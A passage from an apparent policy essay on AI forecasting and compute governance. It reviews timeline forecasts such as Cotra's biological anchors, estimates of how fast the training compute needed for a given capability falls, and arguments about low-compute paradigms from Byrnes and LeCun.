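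### Moravec and Kurzweil

After the first wave of optimism about AI collapsed, almost all the remaining forecasts were based on growth in computer power. Muehlhauser's database contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three extended the trend in computer power until it reached an estimate of the brain's power, and none had much to do with the expert systems that dominated the field at the time.

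Moravec's method didn't depend on the leading approach, which should have protected it from the failure of symbolic AI. But Moravec left out training, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. A computer that can run a brain-sized network in real time still has to run it over an enormous number of examples before the network can do anything useful, which takes far more computation.

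Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extrapolated similar hardware trends and has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test, by conversing as a person would, by 2029. In 1999 he also made many smaller predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers later assessed 172 of them, allowing two extra years, and rated 42% as true or weakly true. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself scores above 85%. Many of the predictions were specific, so 42% is respectable and suggests that the hardware trends were a better guide than Kurzweil's judgement of his own record.

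### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated training compute directly, which Moravec had not done. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then projected when a developer could afford that much compute. A transformative model is one whose effects would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

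The human brain is the only example of general intelligence available, so Cotra used it as a reference point, or anchor. But it isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain. One could count the computation in a single childhood, or all the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons evolved. Four other anchors start from the brain's processing speed instead and calculate training compute roughly as follows:

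training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. D is the number of training examples, which depends on the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, which is how many subjective seconds the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This takes about a second for predicting the next word, but might take months for a scientific project. If H is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much compute. Cotra considered H the largest uncertainty in the report.

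| Anchor | What it measures | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
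| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Epoch AI's summary gives the trends Cotra used to estimate when training would become affordable. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years, and the price of compute to halve about every two and a half years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the biggest economy's output. Combined with the anchors, these trends gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

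The obvious objection is that current methods plus a great deal of compute might not be enough. Cotra had put the chance that they would be enough at 80%, a judgement for which the anchors provide no evidence. Knowing how much computation evolution used doesn't show whether a transformer could achieve the same result with the same amount. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, replies that the need for some breakthroughs would make the forecast too early only if researchers couldn't make them over several decades, with far more money and talent than before. This is a reasonable reply for a forecast centred on 2050, but it gets weaker as the expected date gets closer.

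Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made nearly the opposite objection. He expected a new paradigm to arrive before 2050, because so many people would be looking for one, and to make the calculation irrelevant. On this view, the anchors are closer to an upper limit, based on what brute force could achieve if nobody found anything better.

### What went wrong with the anchors

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the probability by 2050 at 60%. The main reason was that Cotra now thought automating AI research alone might be enough, because the resulting systems could then help automate the rest of science, and much programming work gives quick feedback. Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Finally, deep learning had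 gone two more years without stalling, which modestly raised Cotra's confidence that scaling would work.

Even the revised dates now look late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) reports that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithms, had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had originally expected roughly 3.6-fold. Her spending forecast was fairly accurate. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year, while she had assumed about 30%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers and had described algorithmic progress as the part of the model she had researched least.

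A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, or 11.5 powers of ten higher. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the gap closes around 2041, and at 10.7-fold, around 2031. Cotra's actual median was later because she expected growth to slow. Critics had mostly argued about the choice of anchor, but the growth rate, which few of them had examined, turned out to matter more.

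The same error would be serious for a compute threshold. A regulator using Cotra's rate would expect 10²⁵ FLOP to achieve, after five years, what took about four times as much compute when the threshold was set. At the measured rate, it would achieve what took about 240 times as much.

Yudkowsky's new paradigm had not appeared by early 2026. The largest break in the trend came in 2024, with models that use more compute while answering, but Astral Codex Ten doesn't consider it big enough to qualify. Yudkowsky was still right that 2050 was too late, because he had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or something else would replace it. He has been more accurate about dates than about methods. So far, progress has outpaced the anchors through steady efficiency gains and reallocated compute within the current paradigm, not through a low-compute paradigm.

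### Those who expected a stall

Other critics expected progress in deep learning to stall. Hooker compared ever larger networks to a ladder to the moon in the same year that Cotra's report appeared. Karnofsky was unimpressed by the record of people who said that such systems lacked true understanding, and pointed to Gary Marcus's critique of GPT-3. He thought these critics hadn't defined true reasoning well enough to predict which tasks would stay difficult.

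These critics are hard to score because someone who believes that scaling will never produce general intelligence can accept any amount of progress short of it. Forecasts of particular results are easier to check, and they have mostly underestimated progress. Levermore (2023) scored a 2016 expert survey and found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts predicted, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a hacking test, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

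Forecasters did worse over a slightly later period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

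Todd was accused in 2025 of believing the companies' hype, but he still underestimated progress. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. The fast rise in scores in 2026 probably explains much of the difference from Epoch AI's more favorable result. Eighteen months is also a short test, and all four sources of progress Todd was counting on (pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference and software that lets models act as agents) kept working throughout it. The results are very weak evidence of how the same forecasters would do if one of those sources failed.

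Forecasters were therefore wrong to trust the leading approach in the 1960s and have been wrong to doubt it in the 2020s, so neither habit is a good general rule. But deep learning gave forecasters a measured curve to extrapolate, whereas Simon had only a handful of impressive demonstrations. A forecaster with such a curve has good reason to trust it for the next few years. However, the curve describes one family of methods, so it can't show when another family will overtake it.

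### A base rate for the next change

Without a reliable way to foresee a change, one can at least count how often changes have happened. Suppose there have been three in about seventy years, not counting the transformer. If changes arrive at random with a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is

1 − e^(−3 × 10/70) ≈ 35%

Compute-centric strategies are most vulnerable to a change that lowers the amount of compute used at the frontier. If none of the three past changes did so, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 1 in 5, that the next one will. Multiplying this by the probability of a change within ten years gives about a 7% chance of a change in that period that lowers frontier compute.

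The answer depends on which changes one counts. Excluding expert systems leaves two, and including the transformer makes four. Because XCON needed so little computation, one could also say the move to expert systems lowered compute.

| Past changes | Chance of a change in ten years | Chance that it lowers compute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, neither lowered compute | 25% | 1 in 4 | 6% |
| Three, none lowered compute | 35% | 1 in 5 | 7% |
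| Four, none lowered compute | 44% | 1 in 6 | 7% |
| Three, expert systems lowered compute | 35% | 2 in 5 | 14% |
| Four, expert systems lowered compute | 44% | 2 in 6 | 15% |

The number of changes hardly affects the result, because a longer list makes another change more likely but also adds cases in which compute didn't fall. Reclassifying expert systems, however, doubles the result. The conclusion is therefore fragile, since it depends heavily on how one describes a 1981 program for configuring computers.

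Changes in the leading approach may also depend on research effort rather than calendar years. If so, and if the next decade sees as much research as the previous seventy years combined, we should expect three more changes. The chance of at least one is then 95%, and the joint figure rises to 19%. But a large part of all AI research has taken place since 2012 without displacing deep learning, so changes per unit of effort have probably become rarer. Ignoring the history before deep learning gives an intermediate estimate. If today is a random moment in deep learning's period of dominance, which has lasted fourteen years so far, the chance that it ends within ten more is 10/(14 + 10), or 42%, and the joint figure is about 8%.

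A probability of roughly 6% to 19% is high enough to plan for, but too low to be the only case planned for. It is not the probability of a low-compute paradigm as such. A new method might use less compute at the frontier without being able to do anything dangerous, as expert systems did. It might also make one dangerous capability achievable with little compute while the largest developers go on using more compute than ever, a case this calculation does not cover.

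## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Even if no new paradigm arrives, developers need less training compute each year to reach a given capability. Suppose better methods and data divide the requirement by the same factor, g, every year. After t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is the training compute the capability needs now. If C₀ is 10²⁶ FLOP and g is 3, two years of progress bring the requirement down to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold. If g is 6, they bring it down to 2.8 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Published estimates of g run from 1.6 to 60.

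*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments have to keep lowering any compute threshold as requirements fall, until people can train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and compute-based governance would probably stop working. A card that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would be achievable with a year of running that card in a little over nine years at g = 3, and in just under six at g = 6. This assumes that g stays constant throughout, which is doubtful.

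### How researchers estimate the rate

Developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods, so researchers usually infer g from existing models. They collect each model's training compute, release date and score, and fit an equation that predicts the score from the compute and date. They use the equation to estimate how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same score.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that separates a model's number of parameters, N, from the amount of its training data, D, and they added the release year, Y:

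L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

The constants a and b measure how quickly newer methods make better use of parameters and data. One year of progress lowers the loss as much as multiplying N by e^(a/α) and D by e^(b/β) would. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so g is the product of e^(a/α) and e^(b/β). In the preferred version of the equation, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts g between about 1.8 and 6.3.

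This estimate is now historical because it covers only pretraining and stops before reasoning models, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relied on a 2024 study for its range of two to six times a year. As in most such work, newer models usually had both more compute and better methods, so it is hard to separate their effects by regression. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

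A later project from the same research group, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first measured what extra compute does when the methods stay the same. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with one recipe. Within a generation, a capability score S built from many benchmarks rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

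S = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures how good the methods are. The slope averaged 0.168 over three generations, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The slope is the weakest part of the estimate. Llama 2's slope gives a g of 4 and Llama 3.1's gives 20, and statistical error widens the range to 1 to 50. Nobody has explained why Llama 3.1's slope differs so much, and the project's researchers trust it less. Without it, g would be 4 or 5. They also got a higher figure, about 9, when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

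Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to separate field-wide progress from each developer's own advantage. Field-wide progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period. The midpoints of those parts are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year (g ≈ 3.5). Models released at the same time differed by much more. Even after allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute than one at the 10th, a gap equal to about two years of progress at g = 6.

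The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. On this line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes post-training, the reinforcement learning and other work that follows pretraining. It is probably inflated, partly because developers increasingly tune models for popular benchmarks and some test questions leak into training data. Another reason is that later models use more compute while answering, which can substitute for training compute without reducing the total.

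Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates a factor of about 1.6 per year with both the data and the model size held fixed.

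| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms only, at fixed data and model size | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on one benchmark, 2022–2025 | 3.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score of frontier models | 6 |
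| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The low figures leave out data or come from very small models, and the high ones include everything that makes a later model look better on a test. A regulator mostly needs to know how soon someone else can match an existing capability with less compute. MIRI's estimate addresses this most directly but is also the most exposed to errors in benchmarks. A g of 3 to 6 is a reasonable central range for planning, with more room for error above it than below. Rates based on older models may well be too low, because Epoch AI found faster progress after April 2024.

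Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Unlike these figures, that estimate measures the price a user pays to run a finished model, and it also reflects cheaper chips, competition between sellers and smaller models that cost less to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an analysis of prices that looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining gain was about 3 times a year. Using 13 in the formula for C(t) would therefore predict that training requirements fall much faster than most of the evidence supports.

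### Methods that help only at large scale

The formula also assumes that a better method saves everybody the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain one innovation at a time. They trained small transformers, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so some of them overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations they could not test raised the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

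The transformer turned out to explain most of the missing gain, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. If the removable error falls as C^(−p) with an old method and as C^(−q) with a new one, then matching a new model of compute C takes an amount of old-method compute proportional to C^(q/p). The saving therefore grows as

C^(q/p − 1)

If q were 20% larger than p, to use a hypothetical figure, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the saving by 1.6. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, gave a 352-fold saving.

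The other large scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Advice from 2020 favoured models that were too big for their data, and the waste grew with scale. Correcting this in 2022 reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes contributed 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

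Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the result depends on extending a fitted line across several powers of ten. Small errors in the exponents would change the multipliers a lot. Researchers also know far less about tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The general finding is more reliable than the exact multipliers, since the transformer's advantage was already growing within the range they tested.

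Scale dependence would slow the spread of capability to small developers, because new methods save less compute as the requirement for a capability falls. Suppose the requirement falls by a factor of 6 a year above 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and 2 below that. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then reach 10²³ in 6.7 years, compared with 3.9 years at a constant factor of 6. These rates are invented, but Gundlach and colleagues report a similar contrast. Efficiency improved by a factor of thousands for developers at the compute frontier, but at 10¹⁶ FLOP it may have improved by a factor of only about 20 in a decade, less than hardware did.

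It also makes g depend on the starting point. In a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word, efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. Progress measured against an old baseline can therefore look rapid even when companies have only bought more chips and nobody has invented anything new.

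Davidson thinks this bias matters little for AI companies' internal figures, because they probably compare each model with one from a few months or a year earlier. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had used 10²⁵ FLOP again in 2026, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. The bias is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. Comparisons that span a decade, like the 22,000-fold figure, are much more vulnerable to it.

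Some gains favour small developers instead. Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. Large models can tolerate almost any text, and filtering too strictly would leave too little to train them on. If so, the 12-fold gain from data applies partly to small models only. Anyone can download the public datasets behind that gain. Mertens and colleagues also found rapid progress well below the frontier. Among major developers' models, the smallest to reach a modest score needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period they studied than at the start. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold.

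Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output, may explain part of such reductions. The small model's recorded compute omits the compute used to train the larger one, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate. Distillation lets a developer reach a capability with little compute, but only after someone else has used the full amount to reach it and given access to the resulting model. Restricting that access might therefore slow the spread of capability even where limits on training compute would not.

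### When a lead in compute protects

The access effect, which lets more people attain a given capability, can work quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the performance effect lets the largest investors develop new capabilities over the same period, so everyone else attains each one later.

That delay is easy to estimate. If the leader spends R times as much as a follower, and compute per dollar improves by a factor h each year, the follower catches up with the leader's present capability after

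t = ln R / ln(g × h)

years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts h at about 1.5. A follower with a thousandth of the leader's budget would then be 4.6 years behind at g = 3 and 3.1 years behind at g = 6. At g = 16, the bottom of MIRI's range, the delay would be 2.2 years. The formula assumes that the follower's budget stays the same and that everyone learns of new methods at once. Secrecy would lengthen the delay, and leading developers have published much less about their methods since about 2023.

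Whether the delay protects anyone depends on what people can do with it. Cybersecurity is a favourable case because a developer with a stronger model can search widely used software for weaknesses and help fix them before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the strongest model is only slightly better, its owner can run many more copies. But somebody has to pay for this work and install the fixes, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that companies will always do so unprompted. Some defences also require permission to enter sensitive networks or monitor private messages, which a government may reasonably refuse.

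A lead in performance helps defenders much less where attack is easier than defence. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. The delay is then useful mainly for measures that don't rely on AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or controlling laboratory equipment. The lead also shrinks near a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has added almost nothing to their accuracy since.

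Systems that nobody can control pose an even harder problem. A responsible leader could not safely use one for defence and might decide not to deploy it, but better methods would keep lowering the cost of building another. A long pause by the leading developers has a similar weakness, because the access effect continues while they wait. If a model were stolen or openly released, others could use it without further delay.

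The leaders' advantage also depends on how much of their progress comes from compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to training compute. It grew roughly 5,000-fold between the best models in the first and last parts of their data. Their estimate suggests that followers can't reach the frontier through better methods alone. However, the data end in March 2025, and Kaplan has since reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The leaders may now owe more of their lead to methods, which others can copy or rediscover.

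### The compute needed to find better methods

Most of this progress comes from experiments, which use compute. If finding better methods takes a lot of compute, limits on compute would also slow the fall in training requirements. If it takes little, the fall would continue even under a strict limit.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight processors. A single modern H100 chip at full speed could do that in about eleven hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of those required many chips to test.

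Barnett then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Either limit would be far stricter than a cap on frontier training. A cap that applied only to large training runs would therefore leave most of this research legal, and the research would keep increasing what people could do below the cap. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

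The totals omit failed experiments, which papers don't report, and later full-scale tests, which often use far more compute than the original study. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, although a few produced most of the gains, and it omits secret methods and post-training. On the other hand, the totals may overstate the compute needed, because researchers with less of it would probably use it more carefully. The transformer is the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues identified. Its inventors developed it with very little compute, but most of its advantage appeared only after others scaled it up.

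That could make similar discoveries harder under a strict cap. A method that beats the old one only at large scale may look mediocre or even worse in a small experiment, and researchers who can't run a bigger one might discard it. Compute per innovation has also grown about 2.5 times a year, among innovations whose compute use can be measured. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, on hardware equal to about a thousand H100s, and caps near those levels might start to slow research. But researchers may simply be using the compute they have, so the trend doesn't show that ideas now require more of it.

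Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute is the main constraint on research. In their model, A is the efficiency of current methods, E is the compute spent on experiments, and

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β represents how much harder further improvements get as the easy ones run out, and λ accounts for experiments that duplicate each other. Efficiency (A) eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute (E). If λ/β is 1, efficiency quadruples each year when experimental compute does, and only doubles when experimental compute doubles. If experimental compute stops growing, efficiency still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

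Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress both by limiting the size of training runs and by slowing improvement in methods. Whitfill and colleagues model the effect on the time horizon, which is the length of tasks that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they expected systems to handle month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

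Within two families of AI models, time horizon rises roughly steadily with training compute, which supports the part of the model about training and gives a g of about 3.5. This result does not test whether experiments limit research, an assumption made because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. With human researchers added as a second input, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation uses a staff growing 1.6-fold a year, but AI systems that do research could increase the supply of labour much faster.

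Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the opposite simplification. The model holds the number of chips fixed, lets AI systems take over research tasks, and ignores any shortage of compute for experiments. Better methods then let the same chips do more research, which produces better methods. Progress accelerates by itself only if AI takes over tasks fast enough and each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of effort yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress accelerates in 49% of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is g, the rate of efficiency progress. Progress accelerates in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for g and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

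This disagreement matters for a cap on training runs, because the capped companies would still own their chips and could use them for experiments or to run AI systems that look for methods needing less compute. If Whitfill and colleagues are right about the bottleneck, progress in methods would slow unless the companies kept adding chips or moved many of them from training to experiments. If Tadepalli's model is closer to the truth, g could rise while the cap was in force.

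## What a low-compute approach could be, and who expects one

The savings described so far mostly come from improving one family of methods. Nobody has demonstrated a low-compute paradigm. People who expect one anyway often cite the human brain, which learns languages, mathematics and engineering on about 20 watts.

### The brain as an existence proof

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the answer. One gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for imitating the signals between neurons, and the learning that changes them, in enough detail to reproduce what a person can do. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith says that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software. A single H100 chip can reach about that speed.

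Thirty years is 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so the computation in a person's first thirty years comes to roughly

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

This total is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. A thousand H100s at full speed could perform that much computation in eleven days. But the range of speeds above gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and a system at the top of that range would use little or no less compute than current models. Cotra's lifetime anchor, which starts from the same quantity, had a median of 10²⁸ FLOP because she allowed for engineers' first designs being much less efficient than the brain.

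The usual objection is that this calculation leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the wiring, learning rules and drives that a newborn's brain starts with, and Cotra's anchor for that computation is 10⁴¹ FLOP. On this view, pretraining stands in for both evolution and childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

Defenders of the brain argument reply that evolution can't have passed on very much information. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, which makes 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. An adult brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections, and the genome is far too small to specify their strengths one by one. So evolution supplied a fairly compact method of learning, and most of what an adult knows must come from using it within a lifetime.

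This reply limits how much information researchers would have to discover, but finding it could still be very hard. An encryption key is only 32 bytes long, for example, yet nobody can find one by trial and error. The evolution objection is therefore a good reason to expect a brain-like method to arrive late. It is a weaker reason to expect the method to need a lot of compute once it exists, because researchers have to discover it only once, and anyone who copies it needs only the compute for training.

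Another doubt is whether the first working version would need only a little compute. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as a good upper limit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It also describes the opposing view that the earliest AGI will barely reach human level on the world's biggest clusters, and that this matters more than how efficient later versions become. Needing such large clusters would at least give governments some warning. Estimates differ enormously. The essay contrasts Yudkowsky's claim that AGI needs ridiculously little compute with a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that is several powers of ten above the essay's own estimate.

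### Byrnes and brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, takes the comparison most literally. In his account, most of the brain, including the cortex, runs a general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. A smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, such as hunger and curiosity, that act as rewards. The learner builds a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and chooses the ones it expects to bring the most reward. If researchers worked out the learning algorithm, they could run it on a computer with rewards they chose.

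In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) revives a scenario that was common in discussions of AI risk a decade or two ago. In this scenario, which Byrnes calls "brain in a box in a basement", a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. If correct, this forecast would undermine compute-centric strategies more than any other in this section.

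One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely sit undiscovered for years and then appear suddenly, but offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and a baseball bat with a new shape that became popular in 2025. These show that people can miss a simple idea, but nobody was spending billions on looking for one, as they are in AI. Neural networks are a closer precedent, but their success was delayed partly by inadequate hardware. Hardware can't explain the delay for a method that needs little compute, so Byrnes has to say that the idea itself is still missing.

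The forecast is also hard to test. It predicts that the method will look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, so the lack of a working system is only weak evidence against the forecast. The forecast is based on neuroscience and general argument, and no published system comes close to what it describes.

### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has far more money behind his alternative. He left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In July 2026, he told a conference that large language models are a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

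AMI Labs is working on world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each input into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system learns to predict one embedding from another. Predicting every pixel of a street scene would mean predicting the movement of every leaf, whereas an embedding can omit the leaves and keep the cars. Training also needs a term that keeps embeddings varied, since otherwise the encoder could make every prediction correct by giving all inputs the same embedding. To act, a system would run several possible actions through its world model and choose the one with the best predicted result.

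Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, found that a text encoder with 109 million parameters matched an image model's groupings more closely than a language model 660 times larger. They trained the encoder to give similar embeddings to two texts about the same scene. The image model had never seen the texts. To compare each text model with the image model, they found the ten nearest neighbours of each test item according to both models and measured the overlap. The encoder scored 0.184, or just under two shared neighbours in ten, and the language model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154.

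Training the language model, Qwen2.5, took about a hundred thousand times as much compute as training the encoder. The encoder was trained on 116 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion. Estimating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the encoder and about 8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen2.5. But Qwen2.5 can write programs and answer questions, which the encoder can't. The encoder also needed a special kind of data, in which different texts describe the same scene. Balestriero and LeCun say that their theory doesn't cover world models that predict the effects of actions, which an agent would need. They also found that agreement with the image model kept rising with more training data, so this method benefits from scale too.

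The main project's progress is hard to judge. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story from September, reports that AMI Labs and its competitors disclose little about how far they have got. Interest in world models extends beyond one company. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes them as the next frontier for computer scientists frustrated with chatbots. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried at all about AI wiping out humanity.

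### Sutton and learning from experience

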